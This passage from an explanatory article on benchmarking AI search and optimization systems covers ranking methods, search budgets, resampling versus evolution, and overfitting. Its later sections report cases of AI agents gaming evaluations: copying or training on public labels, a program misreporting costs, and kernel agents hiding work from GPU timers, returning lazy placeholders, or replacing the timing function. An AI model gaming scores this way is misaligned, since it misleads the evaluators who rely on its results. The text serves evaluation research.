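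With more than two solvers, a profile shows how close each one comes to the best, but it can't reliably rank the others. As in the example with D, the order of two solvers can depend on which others are included. Nicholas Gould and Jennifer Scott described this weakness in a 2016 note, cited in *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018). A simple remedy is to draw a separate profile for each pair of solvers that matters to the reader.

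Another remedy is to compare every solver with a fixed program instead of the fastest entrant. KernelBench's fast_p uses PyTorch as the fixed program. Plotting fast_p for every value of p gives a kind of performance profile with PyTorch as the reference, so adding or removing a model doesn't change the other models' curves.

### What to publish

The nine raw scores of A, B and C are enough to calculate all three rankings, but nobody can recover the raw scores from the rankings. Even a relative score of 0.6 could come from 600 out of 1,000 or from 6 out of 10. Evaluators should therefore publish a table with one row for each entrant, instance and run. Each row needs:

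- the raw score or running time, before any division or rounding
- the outcome, such as valid, invalid, crashed or out of time, because a bare zero could mean any of these
- the baseline time or reference score on that instance
- the time limit and the random seed.

The table should include weak entrants and entrants that later withdrew, because relative scores and ranks may depend on them. If the instances must stay private, the evaluator can publish the scores under neutral labels such as "instance 17".

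Imajuku and colleagues could add AI systems to old contests with relative scoring only because they had every human contestant's raw score on every instance. They used the same data to build a smaller version of ALE-Bench, which uses the first 10 percent of the instances from long contests and a new human ranking based on those instances alone. AtCoder's editorial page for ahc025 also links to official detailed standings.

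Evaluators should also announce the main rule before they see the results. Otherwise the developers of A, B and C could each choose the rule that puts their own entry first, and all three claims to first place would be arithmetically correct.

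## Search budgets and repeated attempts

A score depends on a model's scaffold and search budget as well as the model itself, but even a complete table of raw scores doesn't show how much search went into them. When Imajuku and colleagues tested models on ALE-Bench in 2025, o3-high did best in one shot, with an average performance of 1,044 at $0.73 per problem. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, averaged only 769 in one shot, but it averaged 1,217 after four hours of testing and revising its programs, at $2.14 per problem.

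### What the best of n attempts is worth

The simplest way to spend a larger budget is to attempt the task many times and submit the best result. If F(x) is the chance that one attempt scores at most x, the chance that n independent attempts all score at most x is F(x)ⁿ. When scores follow a normal distribution, this gives:

expected best score = mean + cₙ × standard deviation

The factor cₙ depends only on the number of attempts. The table applies it to two invented systems, a steady one with a mean of 1,100 and a standard deviation of 100, and an erratic one with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200.

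| Attempts | cₙ | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1,185 | 1,169 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,254 | 1,308 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1,351 | 1,502 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,424 | 1,648 |

The steady system wins with one attempt but loses with ten. Neither system learns between attempts, so the whole gain comes from making more of them. Returns diminish quickly. Ten attempts raise the expected best score by 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

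In practice, repeated attempts usually gain less than this. A model tends to repeat ideas, so its attempts aren't fully independent, and no score can exceed the optimum. The system also has to identify its best attempt, which is easy when the score is a route's length but harder when the score is noisy.

A change that improves the average can make the best result worse. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tried to train a language model on circle packing by shifting its weights toward random variants that had scored well. The average score rose, but the best packing came from runs that varied the weights at random without the learning step.

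### How much identical runs differ

To use the formula, an evaluator needs to know how much a system's attempts vary, but few benchmarks repeat a task often enough to measure that. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave AI agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

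In one study, three agents were each paired with two models, and each of the six pairings was run 52 times under the same settings. The figures here exclude a few runs that broke the task's data rules. The standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was typically 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When two agents on the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of comparisons.

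A standard approximation gives the number of runs each system needs for a reliable comparison:

runs per system = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

The largest difference between two agents on the same model was 0.0053, and detecting it would take about 65 runs of each agent. Detecting some of the smaller differences would take more than 100 runs of each. These numbers apply to one task, and another task could need fewer runs if the differences were much larger or the scores varied less.

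Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The formula for normally distributed scores predicts slightly larger gains, about 0.009 and 0.016. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad attempts. With ten attempts, the 5th percentile score rose by 0.0240, while the 95th rose by only 0.0076.

Extra attempts improved scores nearly as much as using a better model did. The table gives median scores for a small model and a larger one from the same family.

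| Model | One attempt | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7385 | 0.7473 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7482 | 0.7564 |

If one company reported the best of three attempts with the small model and another reported a single attempt with the large one, the two models would look equally good.

### ALE-Bench at different budgets

Attempts on ALE-Bench are usually not independent, because the model uses the scores of its earlier programs to revise them. Imajuku and colleagues tested several models both in one shot and with four hours of refinement. In the one-shot tests, a model could rewrite its program only if the program failed to run.

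| Model | One shot | Cost per problem | Four hours | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | $0.01 | 1,217 | $2.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | $0.47 | 1,352 | $11.13 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | $0.04 | 1,520 | $7.17 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high scored almost the same with a single attempt, but o4-mini-high was 168 points ahead after four hours. It wrote more than 100 programs per problem in that time, and the share of problems on which it reached a performance of 1,600 rose from zero to 32.5 percent.

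On the ten-problem subset, Imajuku and colleagues also tested three versions of ALE-Agent, a scaffold they designed for these contests. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Average performance | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 1,167 | $7.64 |
| With advice on standard optimization methods | 1,264 | $11.12 |
| With the advice and a much wider search | 1,879 | $100.33 |

Of the rise from 1,167 to 1,879, 97 points came with the advice, and the wider search, with its larger budget, added the other 615. The wider search expanded several promising programs at once and produced about 1,000 candidates per problem, while the lower-budget versions used fewer than 100 responses from the model.

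The larger number of candidates probably doesn't explain the whole 615-point difference. If draws are independent, going from about 80 candidates to 900 or 1,000 raises the expected best score by only about 0.8 standard deviations. To account for 615 points, scores for the same problem would need a standard deviation of nearly 800. That seems too large, because 78 percent of the model's one-shot results on all 40 problems were between 400 and 1,600. Building on good programs must have helped too. A run of the basic agent with 1,000 candidates would have separated the two effects.

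The wider search gained 837 points on contests of about four hours and 395 on contests of one to two weeks. In a short contest, people have time to try only a few approaches, so an agent can beat many contestants by testing more. Sakana AI spent far more, $1,300 on computing, when ALE-Agent won a live contest.

A budget's label can be misleading. Sakana AI calls the leaderboard's smallest budget "Self-refine x1", although it includes 15 samples. Keeping the best of the 15 would raise the score by about 1.7 standard deviations, but the company kept the median sample, so the scores don't include that gain.

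### People and agents over 2, 8 and 32 hours

METR tested agents and human experts on RE-Bench at several time budgets. As Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note, the benchmark keeps the best of repeated attempts. In the 2024 results, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had 2 hours. With 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

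The curves cross because the agents made most of their progress early, while people started slowly and kept improving. Someone would have concluded that agents were far better than experts after testing only at 2 hours, or the reverse after testing only at 32. The agents used 2024 models, so the crossing point is out of date, but the curves for newer agents and people could still differ in shape.

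The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts. For people, this meant taking the best of four 8-hour attempts, which raises the expected score by 1.03 standard deviations under the normal formula. The experts' lead at 32 hours therefore doesn't show what one person would achieve by working for 32 hours. Some of the lead came from choosing among people, who probably differ in ability more than repeated runs of one agent do.

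### Evolution against plain resampling

AlphaEvolve searches by revising its best programs, a method developers call evolution. Scaffolds for evolution can run to thousands of lines of code, so it is worth checking whether plain resampling, in which the model writes every program from scratch, does as well for the same cost.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares resampling and a simple sequential method with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with AIDE, a scaffold for machine-learning competitions. The sequential method shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of score.

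| Tasks | Budget for each method | Evolutionary system | Resampling at least as good | Sequential method at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 ALE-Bench problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Other parts of the setup mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the known bound for circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in one of three without them. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated another problem, all three methods improved their bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better).

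The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, and they think the results would probably hold at much larger budgets. The kissing problem in 11 dimensions gives a reason to doubt this, because none of the three methods placed more than 438 spheres for $20, while AlphaEvolve had placed 593. A tie this far below the record doesn't show which method would reach it first.

Two searches that generate the same number of programs can use different numbers of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks with the model gpt-5-mini. Evolution used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens for each new program, because the prompt contains earlier programs, while resampling used 4,000 to 6,000. Resampling could therefore make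 about six times as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

Oved and colleagues removed programs that exploited the scorers, then compared best scores at equal token counts. Evolution's best score was at most 5 percent higher on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and strategy. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution's best scores on that problem were 23 to 28 percent higher.

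Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage over resampling is often an accounting artifact, but the average advantage fell only from 8.5 to 6.9 percent when they compared the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs. Resampling had nearly stopped improving, so six times as many attempts helped it little. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget they could compare, so its advantage might have grown with a larger one.

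A margin of 5 percent can also be large. On circle packing, two of the strategies beat resampling by about 4 percent, so resampling scores near 2.53 when evolution is near the record of 2.636. But the published records differ from each other by only thousandths or less.

The choice of model affected evolution's advantage more than the unit used to measure the budget did. On the three computer systems tasks, that advantage at equal token budgets averaged about 2 percent with gpt-5-mini but 30 percent with gemini-2.5-flash.

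Evolution also did clearly better in two other studies. In one, *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), the task is to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. With 64 programs per run, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. This comparison doesn't correct for how many tokens each method used.

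*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested evolution on 30 Kaggle competitions. Without evolution, eight agents worked in parallel and started afresh after each submission. The scores are the average percentage of human entries beaten, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, with evolution | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
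| 8 GPUs, without evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 1 GPU, with evolution | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Without evolution, the agents gained almost nothing after the first day. By 72 hours, agents using evolution on one GPU had nearly caught up with agents running without it on eight. Resampling also performed poorly in Gideoni and colleagues' Kaggle tests, so learning from earlier attempts seems to help in these competitions.

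A much simpler method may provide most of the benefit. Beck and colleagues had the model revise the best program so far and replaced that program whenever a new one scored at least as high. With the same number of model responses, the method beat resampling on circle packing and the Erdős minimum overlap problem, but not on a third problem about sets of whole numbers. The method's best circle packing, from a small open model, matches the record of 2.635983085 to nine decimal places.

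Late in a run, an evolutionary coding agent may mostly be adjusting numbers in its programs. On mathematical tasks, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that automatically tuning the settings of one intermediate program often matched or beat the run's final result. This tuning needs many scorer calls but no further calls to the model.

Evolutionary search can therefore be useful, but it isn't a safe default. Developers who credit it for a result should compare it with resampling and with this simpler method, using the same model, prompt and number of tokens.

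### Five ways to count a budget

Two systems can have equal budgets in one unit and very different ones in another.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer calls | candidates evaluated | the cost of writing them |
| Model calls | requests to the model | the length of each request and answer |
| Tokens | text the model reads and writes | price per token, and computing outside the model |
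| Wall-clock time | hours from start to finish | how many machines work in parallel |
| Program's running time | seconds the submitted program may run | everything that happened before submission |

Counting model calls is little better than counting programs as a measure of token use. In the gpt-5-mini tests by Oved and colleagues, tokens per program varied by a factor of 2.5 between tasks and strategies, and tokens per call by a factor of 2.3.

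Token counts don't directly determine cost either. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that, at list prices, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one agent and $1.86 with another. Most of the difference came from caching, because providers charge less for text the model has recently processed.

Wall-clock time is the easiest unit to misread because it leaves out cost and hardware. All three versions of ALE-Agent had a four-hour limit, though one cost 13 times as much as another. With a newer model, the AIRA2 system beat 81.5 percent of human entries in 24 hours, compared with 72.7 percent for the strongest rival, CobraAgent, but AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one. After 3 hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 GPU-hours as CobraAgent, it beat 71.7 percent. The 24-hour comparison is useful to someone with a deadline and plenty of GPUs, but comparing the systems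 at equal GPU-hours is more useful to someone paying by the GPU-hour.

AtCoder contests fix how long a submitted program can run, but in circle packing the running time is part of the search. Beck and colleagues found that letting programs run for 20 seconds instead of 5 could improve results considerably, even with the same number of model calls.

### Reporting a curve instead of a point

The most informative way to report results is to plot the best score so far against the budget used. Readers can then find the score at the budget they have, see where one system overtakes another, and check whether the score was still rising when the search ended. An evaluator who logged each candidate's score and how much of the budget it used can draw this curve without rerunning anything.

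One run gives only one possible curve, so the evaluator should average over several. A system can also divide its budget in different ways. With 8,000 programs, it could do 40 independent runs of 200 programs each or 200 runs of 40. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, calculated the expected best score for many such divisions. On the Heilbronn problem, the best strategy for one run of 200 programs was not the best for 40 runs.

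| Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |
| EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |

EvoX also rose from last place to first on Cloudcast, a task about planning data transfers. That reversal is less convincing because the later study of tokens found that EvoX's top program on Cloudcast misreported its costs.

One objection to this accounting is that only the final result matters in use. A better sphere packing is just as valid even if it took a million attempts to find, and anyone can use it without repeating the search. Beck and colleagues judge methods by the best program found in a practical amount of time, and say they aren't trying to minimize the number of model responses.

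The cost of a search doesn't change how good the resulting packing is, but it matters when judging the system that found it, because anyone who uses that system on a new problem has to pay for another search. A company that will run a kernel on thousands of GPUs for a year can afford a search costing thousands of dollars, while one that plans new delivery routes every morning can't. If a developer credits a record to a new search method, readers also need the cost figures to rule out a larger budget as the explanation.

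The early part of a curve can understate how well a system set up for a long run could do on a small budget. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that their eight-GPU version was slightly behind the single-GPU version for the first few GPU-hours, probably because it was still building a varied set of starting solutions. Its developers might have chosen different settings for a small budget. An evaluator who cares about small budgets should therefore announce the limit in advance and rerun the systems under it.

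## Overfitting to the instances whose scores are visible

A long search also increases the role of luck in the result. A contestant in a routing contest might try 50 values for one setting and keep the one that gives the shortest routes on the visible instances. Some of the improvement usually disappears on new instances, because the chosen value partly suits the peculiarities of the visible ones.

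A legitimate method overfits when it scores better on visible instances than on fresh ones because someone selected it for its score on the visible ones. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. A gap can also occur because the fresh instances are harder. Overfitting can't happen when a task has only one instance, such as packing 26 circles into a square, because there are no fresh instances on which the packing could do worse.

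### The best of 100 equally good programs

A small example shows how selection creates a false gain. Suppose 100 programs each have an 80 percent chance of labeling any row of data correctly. Each program gets a public score on the same number of rows, and the one with the highest score wins. The winner then labels new rows. The table gives the average results of many such contests, calculated from probability theory.

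| Public rows | Winner's public accuracy | Winner's accuracy on new rows | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.4% | 80% | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 | 83.1% | 80% | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 81.0% | 80% | 1.0 point |

The programs are all equally good, so the whole gain is luck. The gain follows the best-of-n formula for repeated attempts, with the measurement error of the public score as the standard deviation. Reducing that error tenfold takes about 100 times as many public rows.

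Selecting by public score still helps if some programs really are more accurate than others. Suppose the programs' true accuracies vary around 80 percent with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, with 1,000 public rows, the winner's public accuracy is about 84.0 percent and its true accuracy is about 81.6 percent. The public score is 2.4 points too high, but the winner is 1.6 points better than a program picked at random.

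### Private instances at AtCoder and Kaggle

The usual defense is to decide the final ranking on instances whose scores nobody saw during development. In its long contests, AtCoder shows a provisional ranking based on one set of instances, then runs the final submissions on new ones after the contest. Its short contests often have no second test. ahc006 had none, so contestants could submit several versions and benefit from one that scored well by chance.

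Contestants probably gained little from overfitting to the visible instances. If a program's score varies by 10 percent from one instance to another, its average over 100 instances has a standard error of 1 percent. The best of 20 equally good, unrelated programs would then gain about 1.9 percent by luck. Different versions of one person's program tend to do well and badly on the same instances, which reduces the gain. Contestants could also test their programs on as many random instances as they had time to generate.

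Kaggle divides its held-back data into two parts. Scores on one part determine the public leaderboard, and scores on the other determine the final ranking on the private leaderboard. An entrant who tunes a model to the public part can lead for weeks and then drop sharply when the competition ends.

Private test data from the same source as the visible data can't show whether an improvement will last. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the private test flights came from the same year. When the researchers tested the finished programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained.

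### The Ladder

A leaderboard that shows only scores can still leak information about the answers. Suppose a competition has two classes and 1,000 public rows, and an entrant submits 100 files of random guesses. The entrant then reverses every answer in the files that scored below 50 percent, so each file is right slightly more than half the time on the public rows. A majority vote of the 100 files gets about 60 percent of those rows right, but still only 50 percent of the private rows.

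Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that gives away less:

1. The scorer computes a new submission's error on the public data.
2. If the error isn't lower than the entrant's best displayed error by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard keeps showing the old value.
3. If it is, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of the step.

Suppose the step is one percentage point and the displayed error is 20 percent. A submission with an error of 19.4 percent leaves the display unchanged, while one with an error of 18.7 percent changes it to 19. When the display stays the same, the entrant can't tell whether the latest change helped slightly or made the model worse. For the random files, a step of five points would hide nearly every score, because luck rarely moves accuracy on 1,000 rows that far.

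The disadvantage is that entrants can't see small but real improvements. A larger public set allows a smaller step, but the step shrinks slowly as the set grows. The leaderboard error is the largest difference between the displayed value and the true error of the best submission so far. For the original Ladder, the guaranteed limit on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of public rows. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. Halving the limit takes eight times as many rows with the original method and about 5.7 times as many with the randomized one. Halving the error limit for a single model tested once takes only four times as many.

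### Why people overfit less than theory allows

These guarantees have to cover entrants who use the leaderboard in the most damaging way possible, but real contestants seem to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants submitted to the public leaderboard repeatedly but the final test data was used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

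Research benchmarks show a similar pattern. Four of the same researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that the field had reused for years. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, recount that models were less accurate on the new test sets, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. Harder images would explain this better than overfitting, which should have erased some of the improvements.

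Bertran and colleagues also review several explanations for why people overfit so little. One is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models are each 80 percent accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, one will be right and the other wrong on about 320 of 1,000 rows. If they share most of their mistakes and there are only 50 such rows, the standard deviation of the difference in score due to luck falls from 1.8 to 0.7 percentage points.

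Another explanation is that a score provides less information when there are many classes. In a two-class task, knowing that an answer is wrong identifies the right one, but with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. People may also use only part of the feedback, for example by reacting mainly to recent results.

The evidence from human entrants may not apply to AI agents. Kaggle usually limits daily submissions, and entrants know that private data will decide the ranking, so they have a reason to distrust small gains in their public scores. An agent can test hundreds of programs on validation data that it sets aside from the training data.

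### What went wrong with validation scores on MLE-bench

On MLE-bench, which is built from Kaggle competitions, agents normally choose their final submission by its validation score. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) raised the medal rate on the smaller version of the benchmark from 39.6 to 47.7 percent by combining a better search method with better ways of revising programs. They also calculated that medal rates would be 9 to 13 percentage points higher if agents could choose by test score instead.

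That figure probably exaggerates the harm from poor selection. The best test score among many programs is partly luck, like the best public score in the simulation. Choosing by test score would appear to help even if all the programs were equally good.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, many of whom worked on the earlier study, built the AIRA2 system partly to find out where the gap came from. They suspected two main sources. The first was that agents computed and reported their own validation scores, which they could inflate. The second was that agents used the same validation data to improve programs and to choose among them. In some runs, bugs in the evaluation code also produced a false perfect score that no later program could beat.

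Random splits of the data were another problem. Suppose program A's true accuracy is 80 percent and program B's is 81 percent. If A happens to get an easy validation set that adds three points, it scores 83 and the search keeps the worse program. If both programs use the same easy set, its effect largely cancels and B stays ahead.

AIRA2 therefore splits the labeled data once, before the search starts. The agent trains on 80 percent of it. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10 percent, and the agent sees the score but not the labels. The last 10 percent serves only to choose the final submission.

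Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their eight-GPU system without this procedure. The first row of the table repeats the full system's results from the comparison of search methods. The scores are again the average percentage of human entries beaten, with standard errors of about 4 points.

| Who computes the validation score | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate program, on fixed hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
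| The agent, on splits it chooses | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The new procedure added 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. One drawback was that the agent couldn't train on the 20 percent of the data reserved for scoring. Two more days of searching brought no improvement without the procedure. When the agent used it, choosing by test score would have added only about 4 more points after 24 hours.

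Choosing the final submission with the untouched 10 percent of the data, instead of the 10 percent used during the search, made little difference. It should have helped a lot if the agents had been tuning their programs to the search data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorization of the data, caused the earlier decline. They add that true overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power.

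Their definition of "overfitting" is narrower than the one used here, which also covers a program that wins because of a lucky split and then scores lower on fresh data, even if it has memorized nothing. The distinction matters for the remedy because a fixed split removes one kind of luck without any additional data. But the procedure changed the splits, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agent all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 15 points came from each change.

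### Strategies that fit into a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that agents might overfit little because successful machine-learning strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may run hundreds of experiments and end up with a familiar type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. Such a short list can hold little information about individual validation rows.

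The argument rests on a bound for accuracy and other scores between 0 and 1. If a search could have ended with any of M models, then with probability 1 − δ, no model's validation score differs from its true score by more than:

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of validation rows, and the list of M possible models can't depend on those rows. With 5,000 rows and 95 percent confidence, the limit is 1.9 percentage points for one model, 2.9 for 100 models and 4.5 for 14 million. The limit depends on M only through its logarithm, so even a large search is safe if the feedback can lead it to only a limited number of models.

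The researchers tested this idea on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. An agent called the explorer tried up to several hundred programs and saw only their validation scores. A second agent summarized the explorer's best strategies in prompts of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received one of these prompts and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. All three were instances of Claude Opus.

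One language model differed from the defaults in about 30 choices. Reproducers matched its performance with a 16-token prompt but did much worse with an 8-token prompt, which omitted the batch size and other settings. Across the eight datasets, the explorers made 41 successive improvements. Reproducers with 32-token prompts came within 5 percent of the explorer's result, or did better, on 38 of them.

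The 5 percent margin is generous on some datasets. On SST-2, where the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a reproducer given an empty prompt reached 91.1 percent accuracy. The best explorers reached about 94 percent, so the empty prompt would also have passed. The test is more convincing on the synthetic gene-expression data, where an empty prompt gave 62 percent and an explorer reached 75 percent.

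The formal guarantee for the prompts is also weak. For a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation rows, it allows a gap of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

A second experiment gave a stronger guarantee by restricting the feedback. After each program, the explorer learned only whether that program had beaten the best one so far. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which shows a rounded score after an improvement. The explorer could make up to 50 attempts and 7 improvements. By the seventh improvement, at most about 14 million sequences of answers are possible, and each leads to one model. With 5,000 rows, the guaranteed limit is 4.7 points. This is slightly more than the 4.5 above because the guarantee covers all seven improvements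 at once.

On all eight datasets, explorers with yes-or-no feedback did at least as well on fresh data as those that saw full scores. On the five classification datasets, the actual gaps ranged from 0 to 1.9 points, while a more precise version of the bound allowed 0.6 to 2.5 points.

In both the compression study and AIRA2, agents that saw only scores from a fixed, hidden validation set overfitted little. However, the validation sets in the compression study had at least 5,000 examples. Some Kaggle datasets have fewer than 1,000 labeled rows in total, so luck can affect validation scores much more.

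A prompt can overfit by recording details of the visible tasks. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used an optimizer called GEPA to improve an agent's instructions. The instructions grew from 5 to 103 lines, many of them lessons from individual tasks, and the agent's success rate on those tasks rose from 62.5 to 70.8 percent. When the researchers added new tasks, the optimized agent's success rate was 54.5 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the original agent. These last two percentages are consistent with 44 trials per agent, which would make the difference a single trial. The researchers work for a company that makes a competing optimizer.

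### Where overfitting ends and cheating begins

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make agents overfit. They told the explorers to maximize validation accuracy no matter what and let them read the individual validation examples and labels. On several datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200.

The explorers' validation results were more than 10 percent better than their results on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the inflated validation results at all 38. They also failed to match the validation results at 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce a result is a useful warning but doesn't prove that the result is false.

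However, the explorers got these gains by training on the validation data, not by selecting among programs that hadn't trained on it. The stress test therefore shows that short prompts can expose direct use of the labels, but not that they would expose a false gain of one or two points from ordinary selection.

Agents also use visible labels this way without being asked. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 34 machine-learning tasks based mostly on Kaggle competitions. The agent's workspace contained the public evaluation file, including its labels, while a private set stayed hidden. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the latest public score and demanded a better one. The default instructions didn't forbid using the public labels.

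In 403 of the 1,326 runs, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) This happened on all 34 tasks and with every model except Llama 3.3 70B. In about half of the rounds where it happened, the agent copied the labels into its predictions, and in nearly half it trained on them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the labels on a task of locating characters in Japanese manuscripts, and scored a perfect 1.00 on the public images and 0.00 on the private ones.

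Models that did better on the private data also used shortcuts more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. GPT-5.4 used shortcuts in 97 percent of its runs. This may be because stronger models are better at noticing that the labels are there.

A large gap between public and private scores can arise by chance, so it isn't enough to identify a shortcut. The Titanic task has only 45 public passengers, so a measured accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of 6 percentage points. The best of 30 equally good, unrelated models would appear about 12 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 inspect the code from each suspicious round. Its verdict matched the majority verdict of human reviewers on 197 of the 214 rounds checked, and most of its errors were missed shortcuts.

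Reward hacking differs from overfitting in how a program gets its score:

| What the agent does | Effect on fresh instances | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the setting with the best public score | usually a smaller gain than on the public instances | overfitting |
| Copies the public labels into its predictions | no gain | reward hacking |
| Stores good routes for the public instances and looks them up | no gain | reward hacking |
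| Trains on the public labels although the rules forbid it | a gain or a loss | rule-breaking |

Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard and also count tuning a model's settings on the public data as a shortcut. They found such tuning in 9.6 percent of the rounds where they found shortcuts. If no rule forbids it, this tuning is ordinary overfitting, and it is hard to avoid when a user asks for a higher public score every round.

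Breaking the rules can improve performance on fresh data. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, either by training on the labeled evaluation file or by computing features from the flights they were supposed to predict. These runs included the seven highest scores on the hidden flights. The programs trained on the evaluation file scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best program that followed the rules scored 0.7695. The evaluation file had given them additional flights from the same year as the hidden test. They would have ranked first on a private test set, so evaluators have to check the code as well as the score.

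An explicit rule against using the public labels helps prevent shortcuts. Chen and colleagues ran four models on three tasks with each version of the instructions, for 12 runs per version. With the default instructions, all 12 used a shortcut. A reminder that the public labels were for evaluation lowered this to 9, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction lowered it to 1. Shortcuts also came later when the user was less insistent. The first appeared in round 20 on average when the user was polite, and in round 4 when the user demanded a clear jump in the score. With so few runs, these figures are rough. Keeping the labels out of the workspace, as AIRA2 does, is a safer way to prevent copying because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

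## Reward hacking of the scorer

Some agents copied public labels left within their reach, but an agent can also attack the scorer itself, by making it record too short a running time or accept a wrong output. Objective functions are more exposed to this than answer keys, because an evaluator with an answer key already knows which answers are right. When the task is to write the fastest possible kernel, nobody knows the best time, so a falsely short time can look like a breakthrough.

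Search makes the problem worse because it keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the scorer by accident, and the flaw produces a higher score than any legitimate candidate can reach. A search that tests 1,000 candidates has a 63 percent chance of hitting the flaw, and one that tests 4,000 has a 98 percent chance. The candidate with the false score then ranks first, and a system that revises its best programs will build later candidates on it.

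### What exploits attack

| Target | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| The clock | works where the timer isn't looking, changes the timer, or slows the baseline |
| The correctness test | gives wrong output that the test happens to accept |
| Stored state | saves an answer from an earlier run and returns it |
| The specification | meets the letter of the task without doing what its author wanted |

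A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and a simple timer may measure only one of them. In *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA describes agents that moved work to a second stream or a background thread, so the timer did not count it. Other agents returned a placeholder that did no calculation until the scorer compared it with the right answer. Some replaced the timing function with one that reported a shorter time.

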